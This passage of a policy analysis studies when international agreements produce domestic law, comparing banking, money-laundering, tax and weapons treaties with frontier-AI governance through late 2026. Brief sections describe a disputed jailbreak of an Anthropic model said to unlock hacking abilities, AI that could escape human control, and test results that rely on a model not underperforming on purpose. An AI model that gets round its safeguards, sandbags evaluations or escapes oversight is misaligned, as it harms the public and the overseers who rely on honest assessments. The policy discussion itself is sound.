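A prototype also doesn't spread by itself, even from a very large economy. Stephan points out in *Regulatory Competition and Anticorruption Law* that for more than two decades, only the United States punished its companies for bribing foreign officials. Other countries began to create competing regimes only in 1998, under an OECD convention. A leading state can regulate first, but its companies may have to wait decades for foreign rivals to face the same rule.

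Industry support helped most in the United States. American bankers' first choice in the 1980s was no new rule. Blom quotes the vice chairman of Chase Manhattan, a large New York bank, who did not think the debt crisis called for "a whole lot of new regulation". When Congress insisted, the banks fought standards that would apply only to them, with Paul Volcker's support. Their second choice was a common international rule, which became politically possible because of the threat of a US-only rule.

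The affected American companies also backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, while many opposed Kyoto and the 2023 version of the final Basel III rules. Industry's position fits the American outcomes well, but companies sometimes support a rule because they already expect it, as the chemical makers did. The FATF recommendations spread without industry's support. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) found that most banks lobbied hard against American-style record keeping and reporting, yet most countries still passed money-laundering laws.

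### Pressure, measurement, powers and crises

Market-access pressure explains much of why states adopted standards they had no part in writing. The Philippines passed its first money-laundering law one day before an FATF deadline. Britain passed a data protection law partly because it feared losing foreign business. Bermuda began to tax profits that other governments could otherwise have taxed. Britain's 1974 act on biological weapons is a counterexample, since Britain did not need it for access to foreign markets, but the act imposed little burden and the government already supported its aim.

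Soft law without such pressure can have almost no effect on national rules. The World Health Organization adopted a code of practice on recruiting health workers from abroad, partly to protect poor countries from losing too many doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined the code's effects in four high-income countries. Four years after its adoption, most interviewees reported that it had caused no significant change in policy or regulation. The study draws on earlier work by Steven Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen, who argued that health treaties need incentives that suit governments' interests, institutions that promote compliance, and organised groups that push for action.

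It is easier to tell whether a law is working when outsiders can measure the conduct it covers. The minimum tax has a rate, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has thresholds in kilograms and tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention had neither thresholds nor inspectors, and the Soviet government hid a huge programme. But legislatures can act without a good measure. Money-laundering laws spread even though nobody knows how much criminal money exists. Measures can also mislead, as the capital ratios of some Japanese banks did in the 1990s. Measurement seems to matter more for preventing compliance that exists only on paper than for getting a law passed.

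An agreement also needs a route into domestic law. The main bank supervisors could implement the 1988 Basel Accord with powers or informal authority they already had, while Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliged its parties to legislate. Neither route guarantees action. American regulators went years without adopting the final part of Basel III, although they had the power to do so, and some parties to the chemical treaty still have no law implementing it.

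Bach and Newman argue in *Even Giants* that a country's regulatory capacity matters alongside the size of its market. They test this by comparing securities trading with personal data. Convention 108 fits their argument. The United States had many computer makers but no general privacy law to offer as a model, while smaller European countries had working laws and authorities to enforce them.

A recent crisis can create an institution without producing a rule. Alexander (2003), in *The Basel Committee and Global Governance*, describes bank failures in Britain, the United States and West Germany in 1974. These led to the creation of the Basel Committee, but its members took another fourteen years to agree on a minimum capital level. Meanwhile the danger grew, as equity at the 17 largest American banks fell from 5.15% of total assets in 1970 to 3.69% in 1980, according to Blom. Congress acted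 only after the Latin American debt crisis. Convention 108 and the minimum tax followed no comparable emergency, so a crisis helps with timing but isn't necessary.

### What eight cases can rule out

Only two of the seven conditions look necessary. Governments with enough market power, or enough control over the activity, must be willing to go first, and somebody must have both the legal power to write the domestic rule and a reason to use it. The second condition is close to a truism, since every rule needs someone able and willing to make it. Measurable conduct may be necessary for real compliance, but the evidence comes mostly from one severe failure, the Soviet programme.

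The other conditions help but aren't necessary. Negotiators succeeded without a prototype in the chemical treaty, without a crisis in Convention 108, and without industry support in the FATF. Market-access pressure is harder to classify as necessary or merely helpful. States sometimes pass laws that impose little burden without it, but in none of these cases did many reluctant outsiders quickly adopt a burdensome rule unless they stood to lose business or revenue.

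With only a handful of cases, it is much easier to rule out that a condition is necessary than to establish that it is. Suppose 80% of all agreements, successful or not, start with a few willing leading states. Even if this made no difference to success, five successes chosen at random would all have started this way about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The table has only eight rows, but seven conditions that can each be present or absent allow 128 combinations. The rows are also not independent, because two concern the same committee and American policy affected all eight. Several conditions usually appear together, so there are too few cases to separate the effect of industry support from that of a prototype or a crisis.

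### A review of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader test in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They looked for every study that had measured the effects of a treaty between more than two countries. In a ten-year project, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 such studies, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. According to an interview with the co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and these covered 53 treaties.

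Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable benefit overall. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some of these treaties may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

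Outside trade and finance, the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to improve results was enforcement, meaning penalties such as fines on states or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because members already had something valuable to lose. The FATF's history also suggests that penalties matter, since its evaluations became much harder for governments to ignore when a bad one could lead to a public listing.

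The review also found that smaller negotiating forums did better, and that treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD had measurable effects while those from United Nations agencies did not. Economic bodies mostly handle economic subjects and often have fewer members, so it is hard to know whether the size of the forum, the type of body or the subject made the difference.

To compare studies with different outcomes, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). This can make a more precise study appear to have found a larger effect than a less precise one, even when their estimates are the same. For example, if two studies both find that a treaty cut pollution by 2%, but one has a standard error of 1 point and the other of half a point, their z-statistics are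 2 and 4.

The review's results also differ from the lags in the table above because they measure whether treaties achieved aims such as more trade or better health, not whether legislatures passed laws. The Basel standards, the FATF recommendations and the minimum tax rules are not treaties, so the good results for trade and finance support them only by analogy.

Later work supports the finding on trade. In *Does the WTO promote trade?*, Campos, Larch and colleagues collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the agreement that preceded it. The estimates varied widely, and some were negative, but on average they showed a significant increase in trade. This does not show whether the review was right about the other subjects. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include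 enforcement. That seems too strong, because they also say researchers have not studied some existing treaties rigorously enough to show a benefit.

### When states copy a rule by choice

Simmons's study explains why some standards spread easily while others need constant pressure. She examined financial regulation in the 1980s and 1990s, when New York and London dominated the markets. In her account, the leading financial centre makes a new rule for its own reasons. What happens next depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule or by doing the opposite, and on how much their choice harms the leading centre:

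| | Divergence abroad harms the leading centre | Divergence abroad does it little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Others gain by copying | Markets spread the rule, and an international body gives technical help | The rule spreads with little organised effort |
| Others gain by diverging | The leading centre applies political pressure, often through an international body | The rule probably doesn't spread |

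Bank capital belongs in the top left. Banks know little about one another's loans, so they use capital rules as a sign of safety. In 1995 the governor of Australia's central bank said that banks outside the Basel standard risked being seen as "somewhat inferior institutions". By 1994 all 129 countries in a survey by the Bank for International Settlements had some capital requirement, and 92% reportedly used risk weights like those of the Basel Accord. Simmons attributes this far more to the market than to political pressure.

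Money laundering belongs in the bottom left, because strict rules in one country make secrecy elsewhere more valuable. Bankers in Liechtenstein complained that even a mild duty to report suspicious customers threatened their competitiveness. In 1988 the United States threatened to shut foreign banks out of its payment system, but this achieved little, partly because the Treasury opposed it and partly because of fears that other countries would retaliate or build a rival system.

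The FATF had more success by having its members apply pressure together. For several years Türkiye was the only member that had not made money laundering a crime, and it changed its laws after the FATF sanctioned it. In 1996 the FATF publicly condemned a Seychelles law that promised immunity from prosecution to anyone who put more than $10 million into approved investments.

Simmons assumes that the United States will regulate whether or not others follow, which gives some support to the claim that domestic regulation comes first. The record on bank capital only partly fits this assumption. American regulators set their own minimum before the Accord, but the resistance Blom describes shows that foreign competition influenced the United States' choice from the beginning.

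The minimum tax also suggests that negotiators can change the incentives Simmons describes. A tax haven used to gain by taxing less than other countries, but once those countries could tax the profits it left untaxed, it did better to adopt the minimum itself. An agreement can sometimes create the market-access pressure it needs if enough large economies adopt it first.

### When compliance proves little

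States obey most of the treaties they sign. In the 1990s, some scholars concluded from this that punishment was largely unnecessary, and blamed most lapses on vague wording, weak administration or unexpected events. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that states choose which promises to make, so they may comply because they chose easy ones. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less after a budget cut but still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music.

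"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) calls a treaty deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty usually offers a greater reward for cheating, so it needs a stronger punishment. In the paper's example, two countries both start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them equally. If one cheats, the other raises its own tariffs again for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because beyond that point a country gains more from cheating than it loses from the punishment.

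The history of trade agreements supports Downs and his co-authors. The WTO's predecessor authorised retaliation only once, and a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation nearly automatic. Downs and his co-authors are more sceptical about the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits gases that damage the ozone layer. They say most of the early cuts in these gases came before governments ratified the protocol.

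The objection from Downs and colleagues weakens the evidence from the Basel Accord. Many major banks already met the 8% minimum in 1988, so their later compliance is little evidence that the Accord changed their behavior. Japan's banks were further from the minimum, and no other government was ready to punish Japan when its regulators tolerated generous accounting. This is roughly what Downs and colleagues would predict when a demanding promise is weakly enforced.

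The Chemical Weapons Convention is a harder test for them. Its ban on stockpiles required fairly little of the United States, which had already decided to destroy most of its weapons. The inspections of civilian plants required much more, and the United States eventually accepted them, although nobody punished it for being three years late. This is probably because a paint or pesticide company gains very little by hiding from inspectors once its trade secrets are safe. An agreement can greatly change what states do and still be easy to keep if they gain little by cheating. The Soviet army had much more to gain from a secret stock of anthrax and smallpox, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to find it.

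## What has been agreed and enacted on frontier AI so far

Since 2023, governments and companies have agreed on several international texts about advanced AI. None of them has inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, or a public list of offenders, as the FATF does. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that cover frontier AI, and parts of those laws resemble the international texts. Few of these laws pass all three tests for crediting an agreement: the agreement came first, the law copied its content, and the legislature would not have done the same without it.

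### How the OECD's definition spread

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Its definition of AI relied on a list of programming techniques. In November 2023 the OECD's members revised their own definition of an AI system, partly so that the European Union could use it. They defined it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The following month, the Act's negotiators reached a deal, dropped the list and adopted the OECD's definition almost word for word. According to the Act's preamble, the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations".

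The EU's AI Act certainly copied the OECD's definition of an AI system. But the Act had already been in the legislative process for two and a half years when the OECD revised its wording, and the EU would have passed it with another definition otherwise.

The same phrases appear in California law. A 2024 statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and the state's later law on frontier AI repeats the definition. The wording is too close to be a coincidence, but neither statute mentions the OECD, and Californian legislators could just as easily have taken the phrase from the European Act.

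### From company promises to legal duties

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and protect the models against theft. That October, the G7 countries issued the Hiroshima code of conduct, which similarly asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, publish the model's limitations, watch for incidents after release and keep the model secure. The code is voluntary and sets no numerical thresholds.

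The AI Act requires much of this for the largest models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. But the European Parliament had already voted for duties on general-purpose models in June 2023, four months before the G7 finished its code. The European Commission took part in the G7 talks and described the code as a complement to the binding rules that Europe was finalising. The two texts probably resemble each other because some of the same officials worked on both.

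A second set of promises, which did not bind any state, followed in May 2024 at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

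Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023 and OpenAI did so that December, before the Seoul summit spread the practice to companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The prototype in Seoul was a private company's policy, whereas the FATF spread an altered version of American law.

The European code of practice of July 2025 is the best candidate for a case of international agreements influencing binding AI rules. It sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it after the G7's Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, and the Act instructs officials to take "international approaches" into account when they help to draw up such codes. A company that signs must write a safety framework, define levels of risk and decide in advance which levels it will accept. This is close to what companies promised in Seoul, and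 it concerns duties rather than a definition. However, the Act's instruction mentions neither the G7 code nor the Seoul commitments, and the EU would have needed a code of practice even without them.

Legal force also changed how companies responded. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the European code, although the Act's duties apply to it either way. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty.

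California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the law does not require a company to hold back a model whose risks it cannot control.

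In the law's preliminary findings, legislators wrote that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all reported consistently. They did not mention Seoul. The timing is also evidence against a direct link between the summit and the law. In February 2024, three months before the summit, a California state senator introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made large developers write and follow a safety protocol. The governor vetoed it that September. California would probably have kept trying to pass such a law without the summit, although it was easier to require published frameworks once most large companies had one.

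SB 53 requires each company to describe how it incorporates international standards into its framework, so a new standard would affect what companies have to explain without another vote in the legislature. The duty is light, because a company need only describe its approach.

New York's RAISE Act draws more on California's SB 53 than on any international summit. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. She said it built on California's framework. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and is due to take effect in January 2027.

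| Earlier text | Later law or code | What they share | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Nearly the same sentence | Stated in general terms in the Act's preamble |
| OECD definition, 2023 | California's SB 53, 2025 | Several identical phrases | Resemblance only |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | EU code of practice, 2025 | Risk assessment, security, incident reports | The Act requires attention to international approaches but names none |
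| Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | Safety frameworks with risk levels set in advance | The same general instruction |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | California's SB 53, 2025 | Published safety frameworks | Indirect, through company practice |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Frameworks and incident reports | Stated by the governor |

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

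The texts described so far are soft law or company promises. The main treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

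Each party must "adopt or maintain" laws or other measures to carry out the convention, so a government that thinks its existing law is good enough need not pass anything new. Parties must ensure that public authorities and companies acting for them use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People must be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban some uses.

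The convention requires much less of companies acting on their own behalf. A party may apply the convention's duties to them or address the risks in other ways, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties far less discretion. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use, and parties need not apply it to national security. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model in its own data centre without clearly falling under the convention.

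There is no sign yet that the convention has led to new law in three of its largest signatories. When the European Union signed, it decided to implement the convention through the AI Act, which it had adopted three months earlier. The United States signed under the Biden administration but has not ratified the convention, and Congress has passed no law to implement it. Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI in November 2026, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

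### Britain's choice to seek an agreement first

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026. By September, he was saying that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to act as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He told his party's conference that this would lead to a "new global code".

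Many legislators wanted a domestic law instead, or as well. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham that month to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or escape human control. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, went further and said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. Copyright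 owners usually enforce their rights by suing, so a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks having to pay damages rather than a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. He was more cautious in a letter of 23 September, which said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

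Burnham set out his plan in detail on 30 November, in evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. Three days earlier, a cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack pointed to AI tools, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

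He also read from a letter that the government's AI Security Institute had just sent him. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. The institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It also thought clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once the acceleration had begun.

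Burnham has proposed an agreement that he calls the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" he wants other countries to agree on. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies. Finally, AI should serve good purposes and be kept from people who would misuse it.

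The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the group's meeting in Miami. The aim is to reach agreement on them at the summit that Burnham will host in Manchester in November 2027. He has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

When MPs asked whether there would be an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter. He pointed to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, which could be used to add some requirements, but acknowledged that it did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The government has given no timetable for a separate AI bill. However, Burnham allowed that AI might move so fast that governments would have to start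 applying safeguards before the Manchester summit. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, also expects that Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically.

Britain did something similar in the 1980s, when it signed Convention 108 before it had a data protection law. But Convention 108 was a finished treaty whose principles Parliament could copy into a statute. The four guardrails are broad aims that a legislature could not yet turn into thresholds or offences.

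### What the parliamentary committees want

Two committees asked for domestic law that autumn, for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its examples are mostly harms that people already suffer, such as sexualised deepfake images, biased profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. An agreement on frontier models would do little about most of the harms in the report, so waiting for the G20 is a weak answer to it.

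The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt directly with frontier AI in its report of 18 November. It pointed out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The institute therefore has no guarantee that it can see a new model before release, or that a company will act when the two disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in British law, and its recommendations include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

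It supports pursuing an international convention at the same time, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. The report contains a good argument for a convention, which is that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. Britain could still set conditions for selling those models in its market.

The committee's gaps and Burnham's guardrails overlap heavily:

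| Burnham's guardrail, 30 November | Related gaps in the committee's report, 18 November |
|---|---|
| Human control | Weak controls on training and internal use; no power to halt deployment |
| Openness about risks and incidents | No compulsory incident reports; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent checks | No legal right of access to models; no independent verification of safety claims |
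| AI as a force for good, kept from bad actors | Too few safeguards when a company releases a model irreversibly |

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Burnham that the four principles echoed his committee's report, and published the exchange the same day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). If Britain legislates in 2028 and the act requires incident reports and independent checks, ministers may well present it as the result of the Manchester Compact. But a committee of MPs had recommended the same measures before Burnham announced his guardrails. The Compact could still have led to the act if it persuaded a reluctant government to legislate.

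Byrne also asked whether the AI companies would accept the principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that people in the companies, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. Their support would count for more if they backed a specific legal duty, but nobody has yet proposed one to them in the Compact.

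Pressure for a domestic law has continued since the hearing. On 4 December the chair of Parliament's technology committee called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten the encryption that protects internet traffic, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026).

### The understandings between the United States and China

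Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails" from President Trump, who had been holding his own talks on AI with President Xi Jinping. After a three-day summit in Washington, both governments said on 26 September that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

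The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American government's account of the results, announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to machines that surpass people. Berkowitz also notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

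The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a financial news report. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The agreement leaves open what the guardrails are, and there is much less public evidence for it than for the September channel, which both governments announced.

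The following day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. "Involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to supervising a system that selects its own targets.

The talks did not settle the main commercial dispute over AI. The United States had tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disagreements over chips and export controls remained.

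None of these understandings yet requires a company to do anything. Two governments can run a dialogue, open a communication channel or instruct their own armed forces without new legislation. That made the understandings quick to reach, but it also means none of them is an example of an agreement that led to domestic law on frontier AI.

The incident channel may eventually create a reason to legislate. A government can warn another only about dangerous AI incidents it knows about, and no federal statute specifically requires American developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. California's law requires such reports, but they go to the state's emergency office.

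China has had domestic rules for generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023, before the G7's Hiroshima code and all of the 2026 understandings. The rules mainly govern the content these services may provide to users, and they require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, though its members have proposed several with very different aims. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one to ban superintelligent AI. Both are domestic-first proposals, since no international agreement requires governments to test frontier models before release or to ban superintelligence.

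Congress has also argued over whether states should regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If such challenges succeeded against California and New York, the United States would lose the domestic rules on frontier AI that it could most easily offer other countries as a model.

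The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

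## Whether those conditions hold for frontier AI

The Basel Accord began with the United States and Britain, two friendly governments whose markets foreign banks needed. For frontier AI, the leading states are the United States and China, rivals with little reason to trust each other.

### Two rivals in the lead

Negotiation is simpler when only a few companies and countries lead. Belfield wrote in 2024 that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies, because nobody else could afford the chips and electricity for a frontier model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that a coalition of the United States and China could attract nearly every other state.

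They also estimate that neither country could achieve much alone. If only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. Anyone in Washington or Beijing who fears superintelligence therefore has a reason to want the other country bound too.

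But the two governments may not fear the same thing. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that the nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. Powerful states have no such common interest in AI, and each of the two governments may suspect that the other would use inspections to learn what its companies can do. In 2026 they agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of incidents, which is some evidence that they are willing to cooperate, but they have not agreed to restrict any company.

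Military exemptions are a further problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems and that similar exemptions recur across the twenty jurisdictions it examined. An agreement with the same exemption would let a government train military models that no company could legally build. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this by covering both armed forces and companies.

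### Which rules negotiators could copy

Europe, California and New York already have laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, so negotiators would have models for both. But no leading AI country caps the size of training runs by law. The chemical treaty's negotiators also had no model for inspecting civilian plants, so they ran trial inspections. Belfield similarly suggests trial audits of data centres before any permanent system.

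The state AI laws that serve as American prototypes may not survive. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some of them. It also reported that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A federal law with equivalent duties would be a better prototype, because the national government could offer it to other countries. A federal law that only removed the state rules would leave American negotiators without a prototype to offer.

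### What the AI companies want

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government feared a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called days earlier for a power to stop any model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. By contrast, the think tank CEPA quotes OpenAI asking for "freedom to innovate"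 and for export controls that help to spread democratic AI.

Companies also negotiate over details. A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed order allows 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

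American banks came to support an international standard in the 1980s because Congress was going to regulate them anyway. The June order may lead AI companies to do the same. It affected one developer, and Rozenshtein says the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking abilities. A company that fears being singled out has good reason to prefer a rule that applies to every developer. So far, though, Anthropic has asked for an American statute, while the banks wanted a rule that also covered their foreign competitors.

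### Chips, cloud services and customers

Advanced chips are the best source of market-access pressure. Belfield counts only one to three companies worldwide at many steps of chip production, compared with at least six manufacturers for each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control. Belfield would deny chips to states that fail to meet an international standard, as would Trager and colleagues.

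This would work well against a country that wants chips and has no other supplier. It is less persuasive against China, because the United States already restricts chip sales there to keep its lead. A threat changes behaviour only if compliance brings relief, and American policy has changed too often for the United States to promise that. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, was puzzled that in June the government was blocking close allies from Anthropic's models while showing a willingness to loosen chip controls on China. By November it had tightened those controls again.

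Cloud computing companies, which rent out chips by the hour, are another point of control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes making them check who their customers are, as banks must, and report how much computing each customer uses. Trager and colleagues propose that cloud companies turn away any developer without a licence.

Large markets can also set conditions of sale, but companies may decline to sell there. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) says that European regulation has led many AI companies to withhold models from European consumers.

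All of these pressures weaken when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough chips can then download and run a copy. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and they trail the American leaders by some months. A sales ban does little to keep people from using a model they can download for free. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues that if such a model has the same dangerous ability as an American one, restricting the American model does not improve security and only moves users to models that no American authority can "patch, monitor, or switch off".

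Some pressure would remain. Training the next model still takes a great many chips, and a business that serves millions of people usually needs a cloud provider, which a government can regulate. Caputo and colleagues also suggest that Britain could offer free testing and safety certificates as an inducement to developers who publish their weights. But AI regulation has no equivalent of the global minimum tax, under which one country can collect the tax that another leaves uncollected, because a government can't add the safeguards that a foreign developer left out.

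### What outside evaluators can measure

An inspector can count chips, estimate the computing used in a training run and check whether a company filed its reports. These checks serve the same purpose as measuring chemicals in kilograms and tonnes under the chemical treaty.

Establishing whether a model is safe is much harder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recounts a 2024 warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that its tests could not certify a model as safe. A small change in a test's wording can alter the score, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. The paper also cites the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability probably lacks that ability, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model that can answer exam questions about viruses may be unable to help a novice make one. The conclusion about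 models that fail also assumes that they performed as well as they could.

The dispute over Fable 5 shows how views can differ on the seriousness of a jailbreak. Before the model's release, Anthropic, the American government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop then reported that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak that unlocked hacking abilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and saw a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

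War on the Rocks attributes the disagreement to the lack of any trusted, standard procedure for judging such a claim. The two sides were in the same country, under the same law, and still could not agree on what the evidence meant. American and Chinese officials would find it harder to agree. An agreement is therefore easier to verify if compliance depends on things inspectors can count, such as computing power, or on whether a procedure, such as a test, took place.

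### What an American president can do alone

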